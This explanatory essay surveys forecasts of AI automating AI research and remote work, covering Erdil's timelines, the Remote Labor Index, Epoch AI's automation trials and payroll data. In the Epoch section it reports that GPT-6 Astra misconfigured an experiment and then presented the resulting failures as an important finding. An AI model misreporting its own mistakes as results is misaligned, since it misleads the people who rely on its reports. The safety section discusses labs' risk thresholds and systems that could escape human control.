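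None of this settles the argument about a software-only singularity, as Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought points out in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A twofold speed-up without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. If the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 applied, and ideas and experiments counted equally, twelve times as much research labour would make algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast, which is close to what Cotra thinks is happening. But no amount of extra labour could make it more than about five times as fast, well short of the tenfold acceleration to which Erdil gives a 10% chance.

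METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against such a limit. He now thinks an accelerating feedback loop is more likely than before, but that "it could still go either way". That seems fair, because Erdil was probably wrong that research would speed up only after broad automation, but he may still be right that research can't keep accelerating on its own.

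### How much of AI research has AI taken over?

Erdil and Barnett's prediction about the order in which jobs would be automated was about full automation, not a large speed-up. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure, which Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, relies on ratings by Anthropic's models.

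A task that AI "leads" can still need a lot of human involvement. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. If Anthropic uses the word in a similar way, people were still supervising the 26% and playing a larger role in the rest.

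The list is useful because the usual measures miss much of a researcher's job. A benchmark may test whether AI can fine-tune a small model, but a researcher may have to coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective. It's also unclear which tasks AI would have to take over before progress accelerated sharply, since AI systems doing research might never need to do some of them, such as writing summary memos for colleagues.

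The AI Futures Project expects the remaining gap to close quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group now thinks that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, and that AI able to do all white-collar work could follow by the end of that year. If so, research would be automated first, but the interval would be so short that the choice of milestone would hardly change a forecast.

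Faster research gives Anthropic better models, but the company earns money from them when customers use them, mostly outside AI research. AI could therefore automate AI research first and still create most of its economic value through broad automation. The evidence from 2026 counts against Erdil and Barnett's view of the order of events, but it has little bearing on their view of the value.

### A warning that may come too late

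Whether remote work or AI research is automated first matters more for safety than for economics. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of job losses to change public opinion well before AI transforms the world. If they are right, governments and voters will have plenty of warning. But if AI companies automate research first, they could build systems that people can't control while most office work has changed little. Someone waiting for remote work to be automated would then notice the danger too late.

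Some warning signs of automated AI research have already appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has another threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which applies when the company observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

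For anyone who wants early warning of dangerous AI, automated research is therefore the better milestone. But it is harder for outsiders to observe, because it happens inside a few companies that have commercial reasons to keep the details secret, as the redactions in METR's assessment show. Remote work is spread across millions of workplaces, where employers, customers and statisticians can see what is changing. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data comparable to the access its own risk teams have. Without that kind of access at every leading company, the public would have to rely on the companies to report that the milestone was near.

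## When is the milestone expected, and how close is AI to it?

In the 2023 dialogue, the median forecasts for the milestone were about 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil. By November 2026, the best AI model could complete about 40% of the projects in the main test of remote work, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Payroll data from 2026 showed only modest effects of AI on overall employment.

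### Why forecasters disagree

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of forecasting model, which estimates how much computing power developers would need to train AI that can do the work, and when they could afford it. The two disagreed about the amount. Kokotajlo thought developers could train AI mostly on short tasks, with a little practice on long ones. Cotra expected developers to need larger models and more tinkering, partly because the language models of 2023 were poor at learning from new material they were given.

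Habryka explains in a summary of the dialogue that the timing of investment widened the gap. AI companies could expand training quickly for a few years just by spending more, but after that they would have to wait for the chip industry to grow. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before this rapid expansion ended, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards.

Erdil gave this kind of model only a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters. He would have roughly agreed with Cotra if it was right, but if it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on a much longer timescale. His median was 40 years mostly because he doubted the method.

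By April 2025 Erdil's median had moved from about 2063 to about 2045, and he gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years. A critic on LessWrong put that chance at 65–70%, and gave AGI a 25–30% chance within three years. Erdil contrasts Amodei, who thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything in 2 to 3 years, with the economist William Nordhaus, who thought transformative AI might be more than a century away.

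The shortest forecasts have held up best so far. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, thinks AI that can do all white-collar work could arrive by the end of 2027, almost exactly the median date Kokotajlo forecast in 2023.

### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

Erdil first estimates when the AI industry's revenue will reach $20 trillion a year, the amount that remote work earns. He uses Nvidia's revenue as a guide because the chip maker publishes quarterly accounts and sells to nearly everyone who builds AI.

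Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so reaching $20 trillion would take a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. Erdil gets 7 to 8 years by assuming revenue keeps doubling about once a year. But from early 2023 Nvidia's revenue had grown closer to a straight line, adding about $20 billion to the annual rate each quarter. Reaching $20 trillion at that pace would take about 250 years.

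Erdil considers the straight line too pessimistic and chooses a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He cites as a precedent internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but grew a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash.

The size of the slowdown matters enormously. The table shows how long a 200-fold increase would take if the first doubling took one year.

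| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 199 |

Erdil writes that allowing for any slowdown leads to a timeline of several decades, but a 10% slowdown gives only 11 years. His own figure of 30% gives 33 years, while his median of 20 years would need a slowdown of a little over 20%. Nobody can predict the slowdown of a young industry that precisely, so the method can't really distinguish one decade from three.

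Falling prices could also keep AI revenue far below the wages once paid for the same work. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who spends twice as much as last year could get 26 times as much work of the same quality. Customers will probably spend only some of the savings on better models.

### Comparing chips with brains

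The second method is to estimate when the world's AI chips will match the computing power of all human brains. If chips keep improving at their present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations by 2045. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy about 10²⁶ operations a second. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁵ for everyone alive, so AI would have about ten times the computing power of humanity. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together had the computing power of only about 4 million brains.

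Erdil gives a reason to think that AI will at first need as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, though it might need less. Computers have their largest advantage on tasks that human brains did not evolve to do, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at longer assignments, such as researching a question online and writing a report. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI takes on the remaining tasks.

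Even if he is right about that, automating remote work doesn't require matching every human brain. If a fifth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers could do their jobs remotely, that would be 700 million people. They work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while chips can run all the time, so computing power equal to about 170 million brains would cover their hours. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also Erdil's figure for a brain, and Barnett estimated that there would be 250 million H100s in the early 2030s. On Erdil's estimate of the brain, there could therefore be enough chips for all remote work more than a decade before 2045.

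Epoch AI also calculated in October 2026 that the computing power under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A shortage of chips therefore looks like a weak reason to expect a 20-year wait, though AI may still lack the necessary skills when that computing power is ready.

Erdil also points out that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, roughly the world's average output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out. He takes this as a sign that AI is not far more productive than people for the computing power it uses. Critics on LessWrong replied that the figure mostly reflects the price of computing. Renting as much computing power as a brain cost around $2 an hour, and competition keeps AI companies' prices close to their costs, however valuable the work is. The critics seem right, because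 revenue per chip could stay flat for years even as each chip did more work.

### The Remote Labor Index

Six months after Erdil's forecast, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of remote work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

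An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Hinchcliffe reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The top score has therefore doubled about every three months. That pace can't last long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

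Some of the improvement up to mid-2026 came from larger budgets and better tools. In the first tests, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, while a second AI agent criticised its drafts. The progress is still real, since an employer would also use the best tools available, but these changes make AI labour more expensive. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, including failed attempts, while the average project cost the human client $633. Fable 5's true cost is lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but the comparison gives some support to Erdil's view that AI's cost advantage shrinks on harder work.

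Clients would also have to work out which results were good enough, and AI is not yet reliable at that. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, and AI agents are still weak at using such programs.

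More surprisingly, AI succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. Many forecasts extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete, assuming that longer tasks are harder. That assumption works fairly well for coding, but on the Remote Labor Index AI could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, and still failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. A forecast based on the length of coding tasks could therefore give the wrong date for remote work in general, since the last jobs to be automated may be short ones that need an unusual skill.

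The index also leaves out much of what remote workers do. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, or that takes months to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index's projects are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job. This seems right, though the index may be harder than ordinary office work in some ways, because many of its projects require good visual judgement and specialised design software, which most accountants never need.

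### Epoch's attempts to automate its own staff

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to measure the missing parts of a job by giving AI their own work. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* starts from the puzzle that AI's effect on the economy remained small even though GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tested AI on several of his own tasks. It failed all of them, although he expected it to succeed by the end of the decade.

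In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version of the test from October. They gave leading models regular Epoch tasks, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards they set for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements.

This doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements, such as suggesting promising research directions, and miss harder ones, such as turning those ideas into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted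 it, but someone would first have had to find the mistakes.

The gap between partial and complete success can also close suddenly. If a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% for each requirement, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example helps explain how scores on the Remote Labor Index could stay near zero for months and then rise so fast.

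Epoch has already removed one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Its researchers now partly automate that task in their daily work. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average score down, which makes it a poor measure of progress over time. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, even though one was the model that had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch is a single research organisation with unusual work, but the contrast suggests that context and judgement are harder for AI than producing a well-specified file.

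### Have employers automated the work?

These tests measure whether work can be automated, but payroll records are better evidence of whether employers have automated it, and so far those records show much less change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) analyzes data from companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It finds that since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has differed only modestly from employment in the least exposed.

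The difference is clearer among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the sample. Employment trends are also related to how much people in an occupation use AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they use it as an aid. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing some junior staff, but it isn't proof, because many young people in exposed jobs work in fields such as software, where higher interest rates may have reduced hiring over the same period.

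Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) estimates lost wages from the job cuts that companies blame on AI. But a company may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, and another may stop hiring because of AI without announcing it.

Freelance work should respond to AI sooner than employment, since clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Clients also seemed to care less about which person they hired, since freelancers' education, experience and client ratings became about 8%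 less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

The Upwork data behind the 7% fall in demand end in March 2026, months before Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, so they don't cover clients' response to the models that made most of the progress. Although the index also draws its projects from Upwork, comparing the 7% fall with the 41.3% score therefore doesn't show that clients are very slow to adopt AI.

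A more recent study, OpenAI and Upwork's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But larger budgets for some projects don't show that total demand has risen, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work.
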